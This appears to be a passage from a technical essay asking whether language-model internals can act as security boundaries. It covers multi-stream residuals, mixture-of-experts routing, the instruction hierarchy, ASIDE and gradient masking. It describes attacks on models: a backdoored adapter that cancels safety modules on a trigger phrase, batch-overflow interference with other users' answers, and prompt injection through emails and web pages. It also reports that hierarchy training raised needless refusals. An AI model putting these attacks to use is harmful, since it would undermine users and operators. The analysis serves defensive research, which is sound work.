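Some newer networks have more than one residual stream, which sounds like a step towards giving each module its own memory. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-Connections*, introduced the best-known version at ByteDance. Their aim was to make deep networks train better. If X holds n parallel streams as its rows, one step of the network is:

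X_next = H·X + wᵀ·f(r·X)

The list r sets how much of each stream goes into the module's input, the list w sets how much of its output goes into each stream, and the matrix H mixes the streams with each other. All three are learned. *Depth Memory* (2026) aptly describes the arrangement as a memory with read and write operations, but this memory has no access control. Every module can read a blend of all the streams and write a scaled copy of its output to each.

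The original mixing made training unstable. *mHC*, short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, restricts H so that its entries are never negative and each row and column adds up to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a major model family that uses this method. The restriction keeps signals from growing out of control but does not keep the streams separate. For example, two streams might start at 1 and 0, with each keeping 90% of its value and taking 10% of the other's at every step. If no module writes to them, they hold about 0.55 and 0.45 after ten steps.

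Designers can leave out the mixing between streams. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites evidence that this largely preserves a model's quality, and several recent models do it. The streams then no longer blend on their own, but each module still reads from and writes to all of them, so any module can carry information from one stream to another. In *GHC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each layer into groups and give every group its own blend of the streams and its own way of writing back. This made training about 10% more efficient than hyper-connections without mixing, and 35% more efficient than a single stream. The gain came from widening access to the streams, whereas a protection boundary restricts access.

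The streams can still hold much of the same information. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. They set two streams to zero, measured how far the model's predictions moved, and then restored one of the two. Depending on the pair, that undid between 58% and 84% of the damage on average. This overlap is useful if something fails, but makes it harder to keep a secret in one stream.

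Developers can train different streams for different purposes. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) trained half of a search model's streams to match exact words and the other half to match meanings. With two streams, the model averaged 0.449 on 13 search benchmarks, compared with 0.431 for a model whose streams all served both purposes. The benefit remained when they removed the mixing between streams, so it came from how the modules read from and wrote to them.

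However, the streams diverged mainly in the last few layers and stayed similar before that. Both tasks may benefit from the same early processing. But Agarwal and colleagues had added the streams to an existing model as identical copies and trained it for a single pass over the data, so the early layers had little opportunity to diverge. In either case, the two halves remained connected throughout.

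### Ledger Residuals

One experimental design does restrict how modules write. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave a transformer two streams with different rules. The first is a scratchpad that modules can add to and erase from. The second, the commitment stream, is append-only, and the model's final answer comes from it alone. If D is the scratchpad and C the commitment stream, each step updates C as follows:

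C_next = C + c·P(D)

Here c is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much to commit, and P is a learned matrix. Vemula called the design Ledger Residuals.

He built it to settle a question about "massive activations". In ordinary transformers, a few positions in the stream take on values up to thousands of times larger than the median, mostly at the first token. Training therefore singles out some positions, even though the mathematics gives none a special role. One theory is that a network creates these values because it has to use one stream both as a scratchpad and for its answer. If so, a network with a separate stream for the answer should not need them.

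The massive activations reappeared in the commitment stream. They were smaller than in an ordinary transformer but more concentrated on the first token (a factor of 3.4, compared with 1.0). When Vemula penalised the network six times as heavily for committing anything, the concentration rose to 4.7. Prediction quality was about the same with or without the second stream. The models had at most 290 million parameters, and he trained each configuration only once, so a larger test could give different results.

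A more basic limitation for protection is that the commitment stream keeps only a running total, whereas an ordinary ledger keeps every entry, so anyone can see when a later one cancels an earlier one. If one step adds (2, 1) to the stream and a later step adds (−2, −1), the first contribution is gone, even though nothing was overwritten. The network also learned the gates along with everything else, so the modules are not subject to an outside authority. These limitations are not flaws in Vemula's experiment, which had a different purpose.

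His paper also describes a *Dual-Stream Transformer*, in which attention updates one stream and the feed-forward layers update the other. This is closer to a write permission, since the network's structure determines which kind of module can change which stream. But the model combines both streams to produce its answer.

### When modules become separate networks

A developer who wanted a real boundary between A and B would have to give each module its own stream and normalisation. To stop other modules from relaying information between them, the developer would also have to assign every other module to one side and fix all weights between the two sides at zero. If A still had to send information to B, the developer would leave a single connection open and use ordinary software to check what passes through it.

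By then A and B are two networks that exchange messages, no longer modules of one network, and the developer could move them into separate processes without changing any output. The page table and the kernel would then isolate them from each other, as they do for any two programs.

There is no exact point at which two parts of a network gain a protection boundary, but where they run is a poor guide to whether they have one. Companies already split large models across many processors, with some attention heads on one and some on another, and add up the partial results. This creates no boundary, because every part still receives the complete residual stream. A better test is whether something outside both parts can see everything that passes between them and block some of it.

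The residual stream can also carry far more data than text. In GPT-2 Small, it holds 768 numbers per token at each layer, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. Choosing one token from the model's vocabulary of 50,257 takes less than 16 bits. A program that checks the text passed between two services may be fooled by it, but it can at least require a number or a choice from a short list. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for 768 numbers whose meaning depends on the weights of the modules that write and read them. Two networks that exchanged whole vectors would therefore have a formal boundary but very little control over what crossed it.

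Complete separation also prevents modules from building on each other's partial results without a specified format, which is what makes a single network efficient. The parts of a monolithic kernel share a table of cached disk blocks in much the same way. Microkernel designers eventually showed that separation reduced performance by only a few per cent, but there is no comparable measurement for the modules of a large language model.

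### Is learned separation good enough?

Training may well provide enough separation for ordinary mistakes. If A's output disturbs B in a way that makes the model's predictions worse, training separates the two, adjusting billions of weights at once without anyone writing a policy. The narrow channels in *Talking Heads* and the specialised streams of Agarwal and colleagues both developed this way, and developers can also train for separation more deliberately. A company that wants to keep French grammar from interfering with German in its translation model doesn't need a reference monitor.

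Even then, the separation is reliable only in situations that training covered. *Talking Heads* found that GPT-2 used just three dimensions to track the positions of items in a list. When a list was long, the items crowded together in that small space and the model had trouble copying the right one, whereas a page table stays equally strict as a program's memory fills up.

Modules trained together are trained for the same objective, but developers often add parts from elsewhere, and these may be hostile. Suppose the online shop downloads a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, from a stranger who says it improves the model's Spanish. The adapter's output goes into the residual stream like any other module's. Whoever made it could have trained it to imitate the direction that means "approved", to cancel what a safety-related module wrote, or to write numbers so large that normalisation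 shrinks everything else to almost nothing. Training limited interference among the original modules, but the adapter wasn't present during that training.

Testing the combined model might not reveal this, since the adapter could work normally until a particular phrase appears. An attacker without an adapter can try something similar by searching for inputs that drive the existing modules into states they never reached in training. In the MINIX 3 experiments, too, resistance to accidental faults didn't guarantee resistance to attacks, but the kernel still limited what a hostile driver could reach. No such limit exists inside a network. If the shop wants the adapter, it should run the whole modified model as a separate service, give it no permissions beyond translation, and treat all its output as if the stranger had written it.

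## Mixture-of-experts layers: separate weights, shared activations

Mixture-of-experts models look more divisible than other transformers because their experts have separate weights, but the experts all work on the same residual stream. The experts are smaller feed-forward networks that replace the usual feed-forward layer, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. A model can therefore store many more parameters than it uses for any one token. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and it lists Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS among the other models with this design.

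### One layer, step by step

Suppose a small layer has four experts and uses two of them for each token.

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with one row per expert. This gives each expert a score, say 2, 1, 0 and −1.
2. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Here they are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.
3. The software keeps the two largest weights and skips the other experts. Many models then rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.
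4. Experts 1 and 2 each process the whole vector. If they return (1, 0) and (0, 2), the weighted sum is (0.73, 0.54).
5. The layer adds this sum to the stream, so a stream of (3, 1) becomes (3.73, 1.54).

With g₁ and g₂ for the final weights and E₁ and E₂ for the experts, the whole layer is:

x_next = x + g₁·E₁(x) + g₂·E₂(x)

Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token. In the larger version of *DeepSeek-V4*, each layer has one shared expert and 384 others, and the router picks six of the 384 for each token.

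### What the experts share

Experts can run on separate hardware. One deployment of DeepSeek-V3 places one expert on each of 256 graphics processors and uses another 64 for extra copies of the busiest experts. *FaaSMoE* (2026) describes a system that runs blocks of about 20 experts as separate cloud functions. A process boundary can then keep one block from reading another's memory. But a central program still sends token vectors to the experts and combines the results.

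| Part of the layer | Separate for each expert? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Hardware | Sometimes |
| Input | No, every chosen expert gets the same complete vector |
| Output | No, later modules receive only the sum |
| Router | No, one router scores all the experts |
| Training signal | No, one prediction error adjusts the router and all the experts in use |

Like other modules, experts can cancel each other's output. In the example, expert 2 could cancel expert 1's output by returning about (−2.7, 0). Experts also learn to complement each other because they train together, so one expert may be of little use without the others.

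### EMO: experts that work without the rest

Experts could still be modules in a useful sense if a developer could run a few of them without the rest. This works badly with standard models because their experts tend to specialise in kinds of word, such as prepositions or definite articles. Almost every document contains all of these, so processing it requires most of the experts.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changed the training so that experts would group by subject. For each training document, the router averages its weights over all the tokens and keeps only the highest-scoring experts, for example 32 out of 128, as that document's pool. It must then choose every token's experts from that pool. The documents have no subject labels, so the method relies on the tokens in one document usually sharing a subject. The pool size varies at random during training so that the finished model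 works with subsets of many sizes.

Training normally includes a penalty for using experts unevenly. Software often calculates this penalty over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over a much larger set, so that the model used all its experts across documents while each document's tokens stayed within its pool of experts.

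They trained EMO and a standard model of the same design, each with 14 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The complete models performed about equally well. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, compared with 42.4% for the standard model, but it did slightly worse on mathematical word problems. Wang and colleagues then used a few sample questions to find the most relevant experts for each subject, and removed the rest:

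| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 percentage point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the 15-point loss leaves the standard model not far above chance. EMO's subsets also matched or beat models of the same size that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues retrained a subset of 32 experts and put it back into the complete model. This improved the complete model, although the subset did better alone.

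This is good evidence that experts can be modules for saving memory, and perhaps for maintenance. Wang and colleagues also suggest switching off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, but their experiments give less support to that idea. They show that the experts chosen for mathematics are enough to do mathematics. A protection boundary would require that the other experts can't do it, which the experiments don't show. Each subset also keeps the attention heads and the shared expert, which every subject uses.

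### Switching off experts in Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested whether removing experts removes one function and spares others. The researchers used Command A+, a standard model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. They used the router's choices to pick six families of 16 experts each, for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning, and registered their predictions before removing any experts. A family counted as selective if removing it damaged its own function more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it damaged any related function.

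Under the stricter of two statistical rules, only the Arabic family qualified as selective. Removing the mathematics family, for example, also lowered general reasoning scores, though that test was small. Removing the Arabic family weakened the model's ability to predict Arabic text but didn't eliminate it. The model went from being about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones to as if it were choosing among 49, a severe loss but still far better than guessing from the whole vocabulary. These results show that sending a token to an expert does not confine a function there, although they come from one model and can't establish how common selective families are.

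Individual neurons may be a better unit to look at than whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they contributed to each domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. The models did specialise, but the neurons for one domain were spread over experts that also served other domains.

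Developers can instead train expert models separately and learn the router afterwards, which separates the training signal as well as the weights. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* recommends this approach, partly because a developer could then remove an expert trained on private data. But Wang and colleagues say that dividing the data into fixed domains beforehand limits how good the complete model can become.

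### Eight tokens and four experts

Users' requests in the same batch have separate vectors, but they may compete for places in an expert. Designers may limit how many tokens an expert accepts, since reserving room for the worst case wastes computation and memory. The usual limit is:

places per expert = C × tokens in the batch × experts per token / number of experts

C is a margin for uneven demand. With eight tokens, four experts, one expert per token and C = 1, each expert has 8 / 4 = 2 places. Suppose Ann's request supplies the first four tokens and Ben's the last four, and the software assigns places in order:

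| Token | User | Highest-scoring expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1 | Accepted |
| 2 | Ann | 2 | Accepted |
| 3 | Ann | 1 | Accepted, and expert 1 is now full |
| 4 | Ann | 3 | Accepted |
| 5 | Ben | 1 | Dropped |
| 6 | Ben | 2 | Accepted |
| 7 | Ben | 4 | Accepted |
| 8 | Ben | 3 | Accepted |

Token 5 is the third token for expert 1, so no expert processes it in this layer, and its vector passes unchanged to the next layer. If Ann had worded her request differently and token 3 had gone to expert 4, expert 1 would have processed token 5. Ann's text therefore affects Ben's answer, even though neither can read the other's data.

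Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker could do this on purpose. They filled most of a batch with their own requests and randomly changed the wording until those requests took the place that another user's token needed. The model's most likely answer to 1 + 1 changed from 2 to 1. They presented this as a toy demonstration, in which the attacker had to control the rest of the batch and its order, and see the model's probabilities for the victim's answer. The researchers also had to add a capacity limit to the model, Mixtral, which had none by default. The attack failed without this limit or with a looser one.

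### Whether current servers remove the interference

Dropless routing removes this problem by organising the computation so that every token reaches its chosen experts, however uneven the demand. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that, without it, even giving each expert room for twice the average load leaves at least half the places empty, and some experts can still overflow.

However, some newer methods save time by making requests depend on each other again. A server has to load the weights of every expert that any token in the batch needs. If each token uses 8 of 128 experts, a batch of 16 tokens needs about 82 on average. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets each token keep its first few choices but fills the rest only from experts that the server is already loading for other tokens. In one Qwen3 model, this cut the time spent in expert layers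 by 39% without a significant loss of accuracy. *XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) chooses a set of experts for the whole batch, mainly by total score, and restricts every token to that set. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) returns to dropping tokens, and reports that dropping 12% of the overloaded tokens made a version of Mixtral 85% faster.

Good average accuracy on ordinary batches is weak evidence of good accuracy on a batch that an attacker has designed. The method of Oncescu and colleagues should be the safest of the three against such an attack, because other tokens in the batch cannot keep a token from its first-choice experts.

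A weaker form of interference affects nearly all language models, with or without experts. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Server software changes the order to suit the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason a model can answer the same question differently even when it always picks the most likely token. In tests of three models without experts, *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

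Routers can magnify the effect. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) points out that if two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one the token goes to. In a small comparison in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), mixture-of-experts models were at least as sensitive to the batch as other models, but the tests did not record whether tokens had changed experts.

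Servers can avoid the rounding differences by always adding in the same order. vLLM, a program for running models, offers this as an option, according to its *batch invariance* documentation. The fixed order can reduce throughput. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% for Llama-3 models in another such program, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown is why operators mostly use such methods for debugging and verification. DeepSeek's engineers, however, report minimal overhead for the version they built for DeepSeek-V4.

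A server with both dropless routing and a fixed order of addition would prevent Ann's request from changing Ben's answer, but not from delaying it. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a short request took 38% longer per token when it shared a batch with one very long request, and 80% longer with two. Such delays could create a covert timing channel, like those in shared processors.

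### Why the router is not a reference monitor

The router only determines where computation happens, by multiplying a vector by weights learned in training because they improved predictions. It is a little like Anderson's reference monitor in that every token must pass through it to reach one of the selectable experts, but it has no list of permitted uses and no record of who wrote the text.

Other modules can't change the router's weights while the model runs, but they can change its choice of experts by changing the vector it reads, and a user can do the same by choosing different words. Even accidental changes to the vector may alter the choice. In the experiments in *Variational Routing* (2026), adding small amounts of meaningless noise to router inputs in a small model made the choice of experts unstable in several groups of layers. A permission check that changed its decisions under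 such noise would be too unreliable to use.

In DeepSeek-V4's first three mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed formula assigns experts based on the token's ID, so neither noise nor another module can alter the assignment. But this isn't a permission check, because the same token goes to the same experts whether the developer or a stranger wrote it.

Ordinary software can enforce permissions on experts. Salomone and colleagues switched off certain experts by setting their router scores to minus infinity before the router made its selection, and the number of tokens reaching those experts fell to zero. A company could do the same for customers who lack the required clearance, and no prompt could get around it. This would be a real protection boundary around the experts' weights, but the company would not know how much of the forbidden function the remaining experts could still perform.

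## Separating instructions, data and skills by training

A developer can control training so that a function develops in known weights from the start, instead of switching off experts afterward. Developers also train models to treat some of the text they read as instructions and the rest as data, a separation that computers have hardware for.

### Writable or executable, but not both

A program's instructions and its data are both stored as numbers in memory. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved room for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the program may then run some of the attacker's bytes as code.

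Each entry in the page table records whether the program may write to that page and whether the processor may run instructions from it. Under a rule known as W⊕X, no page allows both at once. Input has to go into a writable page, so if the program jumps to bytes an attacker supplied as input, the processor raises a fault instead of running them. This defence doesn't depend on judging whether the bytes look malicious.

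The rule doesn't stop every attack, because an attacker may still be able to misuse code already in the program. It also needs an exception for a browser's JavaScript compiler, which has to write new code and then run it. The compiler has the kernel change a page from writable to executable once the code is ready.

Other systems have also had to separate commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so callers could whistle commands to it. A standard introduced in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. In SQL injection, text from a web form similarly becomes part of a database command. Programmers prevent this with prepared statements, which send the database a command with placeholders and supply the text separately.

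A context window has no equivalent. The model starts from the same vector for the word "delete" whether it appears in the user's request or a stranger's email. Developers put special markers between their own instructions, the user's messages and tool results, but the model has to learn what the markers mean. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), the NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, states that current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes the agency's view that there may never be a fix as good as the one for SQL injection.

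Complete separation would also make agents less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that to use a tool, an agent has to follow the tool's documentation, which comes from outside. They compare this to a program that loads extra code while it runs. Browsers do this with almost every page, but they can usually identify the address each script came from, and they run it in a sandbox. An agent often has no reliable record of where a new instruction came from and no sandbox to try it in.

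### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI first tried training the model to rank its instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that models treated every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode. The researchers gave the highest privilege to the developer's system message, less to user messages and the least to tool results. A model should follow lower-privilege instructions that fit with the higher ones and ignore those that conflict.

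"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two main ways of building training examples. For compatible instructions, a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" is split into pieces, which are placed at different levels of the hierarchy. The model must give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it must answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one. If the developer asks for a translation and the text contains a command, the model should translate the command.

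The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also helped against kinds of attack left out of the training data. However, the model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI's current hierarchy has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a process of elimination. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that level i would accept. Starting from the top, each level narrows the choice if it can:

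Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the developer asks for valid JSON, the user asks for French, and a web page tells the model to reply in plain prose. A response can satisfy the first two instructions by putting French text in JSON, but no response can satisfy all three, so the model should ignore the web page's instruction. A kernel could apply such a rule by comparing stored numbers, but the model has to recognise the instructions, work out whether they conflict and then obey the rule.

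To train this, Guo and colleagues prepared simple tasks, each with a high-level instruction, an empty slot for a lower-level message and a short program that grades the response. For example, the instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" or never to reveal a certain PIN. A training step then works as follows:

1. A second model, the attacker, writes a message for the slot that tries to make the first model break the instruction.
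2. It tests the message on the current version of the first model, sees the grade and revises the message, up to a fixed number of times.
3. The first model answers the final version several times, and the program grades each answer.
4. Training adjusts the first model's weights to make the answers that passed more likely.

The attacks get harder as the model improves, because the attacker always targets the latest version. A program does the grading because a language model judge could also be fooled.

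A model could also score well by refusing everything, so some tasks penalise refusal. In one, the developer gives the model a password and says it isn't confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

They used the method on GPT-5-Mini:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
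| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to prompt injection, OpenAI's own fixed test | 44% | 100% |
| Conflicts between system and developer instructions | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers were 127 paid testers who could refine their attempts and shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type that they broke. They succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, even though the model had a perfect score on the fixed prompt-injection test. Using the same model to check the answers reduced this to 7.1%. The improvement is large, but the difference between the two tests shows that a perfect score against known attacks is poor evidence that a model will resist people who keep trying. The small drop in chat quality is acceptable for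 an agent that reads strangers' text.

Real agents may need more than four levels, since their instructions can come from a company, a team, a user, several tools and other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models on conflicts among many levels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right. GPT-5.4 got 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. Human checks suggested that a score of at least 80% was possible. These models are no longer the newest, but the result suggests they learned to handle particular pairs of levels without learning a general rule for comparing them.

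*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains LLMs to follow a five-level instruction hierarchy and penalises violations near the top more heavily. It compares the hierarchy to a "no write up" rule in computer security, under which a less trusted program can't alter more trusted data. An operating system's kernel would block the write, whereas here the rule is a pattern that the model has learned to follow.

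### ASIDE: marking data in the vectors

The instruction hierarchy leaves the model to keep track of which text came from where. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put that information into the vectors themselves. A model begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. ASIDE uses the normal embedding if the token is part of an instruction and rotates it by 90 degrees if the token is data. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs:

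(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) becomes (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged, so later layers can tell the two apart. For example, if the embedding for "delete" in an instruction is (3, 1, 0, 2), the same word in an email treated as data becomes (−1, 3, −2, 0), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original.

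Software outside the model assigns the roles. An email program, for example, would label the user's request as instructions and all the emails as data. An attacker can write anything in an email but can't stop the program from labeling it as data and rotating it.

Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then trained them on about 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions on the same examples, using special tokens and a written explanation to show which parts were data.

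The main measure used to evaluate ASIDE is the SEP score, which is based on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test inserts an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into each pair, once among the instructions and once in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the probe when it is among the instructions but not when it is in the data. ASIDE raised the score of every model, by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points. Qwen3 8B, for instance, went from 45.3% to 71.4%.

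The largest gain, for Mistral 7B, calls for some caution because that model also became less likely to carry out instructions in the same dataset at all (25.3%, compared with 45.0% for the standard version). Zverev and colleagues suspect this measurement is unreliable, since a second test showed no loss of quality. The other five models stayed about as useful as before.

ASIDE also reduced the average success rate of hidden instructions on two benchmarks, called BIPIA and StruQ:

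| Where the attack appears | Standard models | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary text (BIPIA) | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| In computer code (BIPIA) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| After the data (StruQ) | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Before and after the data (StruQ) | 45% | 36% |

Results varied widely around these averages. When the attack came after the data, Mistral's rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6%, but Llama 2 7B's barely changed. When users themselves tried to override the instructions, ASIDE helped on two tests, made little difference on a third and none on a fourth.

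The experiments used small models without safety training, so they don't show how much ASIDE would help a leading model that already resists most attacks. They also cover only single exchanges. An agent that works in many steps reads its own earlier output, and someone has to decide whether to label that output as instructions or data. If the agent has summarised a hostile email, labelling the summary as an instruction would remove the data label from the attacker's text. Labelling it as data is safer, but then more and more of the agent's own notes become data, much as in label explosion.

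### The fixed mark and the learned response

The two parts of ASIDE provide very different assurance. Ordinary software applies a fixed rotation every time, but how the model responds to a rotated token depends on weights learned in training.

Zverev and colleagues tested both parts. To check the mark, they trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the vectors inside Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, the classifier was 100% accurate on the vectors that enter the first layer, whereas in a standard model it became reliable only after several layers. An earlier method called ISE adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them as ASIDE does. Its mark was just as clear at first, but in later layers the separation fell to about the standard model's level.

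The ASIDE paper identifies a direction in the model's vectors that indicates "this is an instruction". In the standard model, 39% of the tokens in probes hidden in the data activated this direction by mistake. ASIDE lowered the share to 15%. Giving the probes ordinary embeddings, as if they were instructions, made an ASIDE model carry them out almost twice as often. So marking tokens as data causes some of the resistance to the probes, but the model still obeyed some probes whose tokens were all marked correctly.

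Under W⊕X, the page table marks a page as non-executable, and the processor enforces the mark. ASIDE also marks data, but it relies on the same network that the attacker is trying to influence to enforce the mark. The mark can also be lost, because attention heads copy information from data tokens into the streams of other tokens, and nothing forces them to copy the mark with it.

### Gradient routing: choosing which weights learn

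Training can also separate skills. In an ordinary training step, the model predicts the next token, and the software calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of the gradients, depending on the training text, so that chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. The model still uses the whole network to make predictions.

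In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues restricted training on the word "California" so that it updated only the connections to a single number in the residual stream of the middle layers. After training, adding a constant to that number made the model write about California. The number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the restriction had never applied to those words. Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". They suggest that once part of a network is useful for a subject, the model also uses that part for similar text, which reduces the need to learn the same thing elsewhere.

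They then tried to confine knowledge of virology in a model with 700 million parameters. For 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", only 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers could learn. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than its predictions of biology text. Brief retraining on ordinary text and two biology examples repaired most of the damage, but the model remained about 20% more uncertain on biology and 3% on ordinary text. The knowledge was therefore partly localised, but the model also relied heavily on those neurons for other text.

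Training can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to walk to one of two squares on a small grid, a diamond or a ghost, and gave it a separate expert for each. When the trainer could see which square the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned. With the diamond expert alone, the agent did about as well with oversight 5% of the time as other methods did with oversight 30% of the time. The simulated world was very simple, and the method works only if the agent still behaves sensibly after losing an expert.

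### Selective gradient masking, step by step

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a reserved part of each layer, made up of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons.

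As an example, a model takes a training step on an article about enzymes. Two of its weights are a reserved weight of 0.50 and a general weight of 0.80.

1. The article runs through the whole network, including both weights, and the model predicts each next token.
2. The software calculates gradients of 0.2 for the reserved weight and −0.3 for the general one.
3. Because a classifier has labelled the article as biology, the software replaces the second gradient with zero.
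4. It multiplies each gradient by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result. The reserved weight becomes 0.48, and the general weight stays at 0.80. In ordinary training, it would have become 0.83.

Other articles get different treatment:

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | General only | General only |
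| Unlabelled | All | All |

The method in the second row trains the general weights to work without the reserved ones. The Wikipedia experiment applied it to 10% of the articles outside biology and treated the rest as unlabelled. After training, the software sets all the reserved weights to zero. Unlike in EMO, the developers choose both the subject and the reserved weights.

The usual alternative is to leave biology articles out of the training data. Removing all the biology this way is hard, because articles about medicine or farming may contain some too. Shilov and colleagues compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a filter that removed only biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It needed 5% to 6% more computation than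 ordinary training to reach the same level of general knowledge.

The masked model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to catch up with a model that had learned the subject normally, the same amount as the model trained with the stricter filter. A model treated with a common method intended to remove knowledge after training needed only 13 million.

A separate experiment measured how much knowledge leaks into the general weights when labels are missing. It used models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. One model's training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of less than 1%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

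That trend is encouraging, but the largest model tested was tiny, and Spanish is easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities. They also expect that supplying some of the missing knowledge in the prompt could restore it.

### Why a limit on learning is not a limit on access

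The masks control which weights change during training and are not applied when the finished model runs. Until the developer deletes the reserved heads and neurons, they read the same residual stream as every other module and add their output to it. A head trained only on biology articles can still read a password in the context window. General modules can use the output of the reserved ones, and did so throughout training on the unlabelled text.

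A company might similarly allow only one team to edit a program, but that rule doesn't limit which files the program can open when it runs.

Deleting weights provides a firm limit, because weights set to zero can't contribute anything. Shilov and colleagues note that a single training run can therefore produce two models, a complete one for trusted users such as medical researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. This is more promising than switching off experts in a standard model, because the training has pushed the knowledge into the weights that the company removes. How much knowledge the deletion removes still depends on how much leaked into the remaining weights during training.

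### How much should a developer rely on training?

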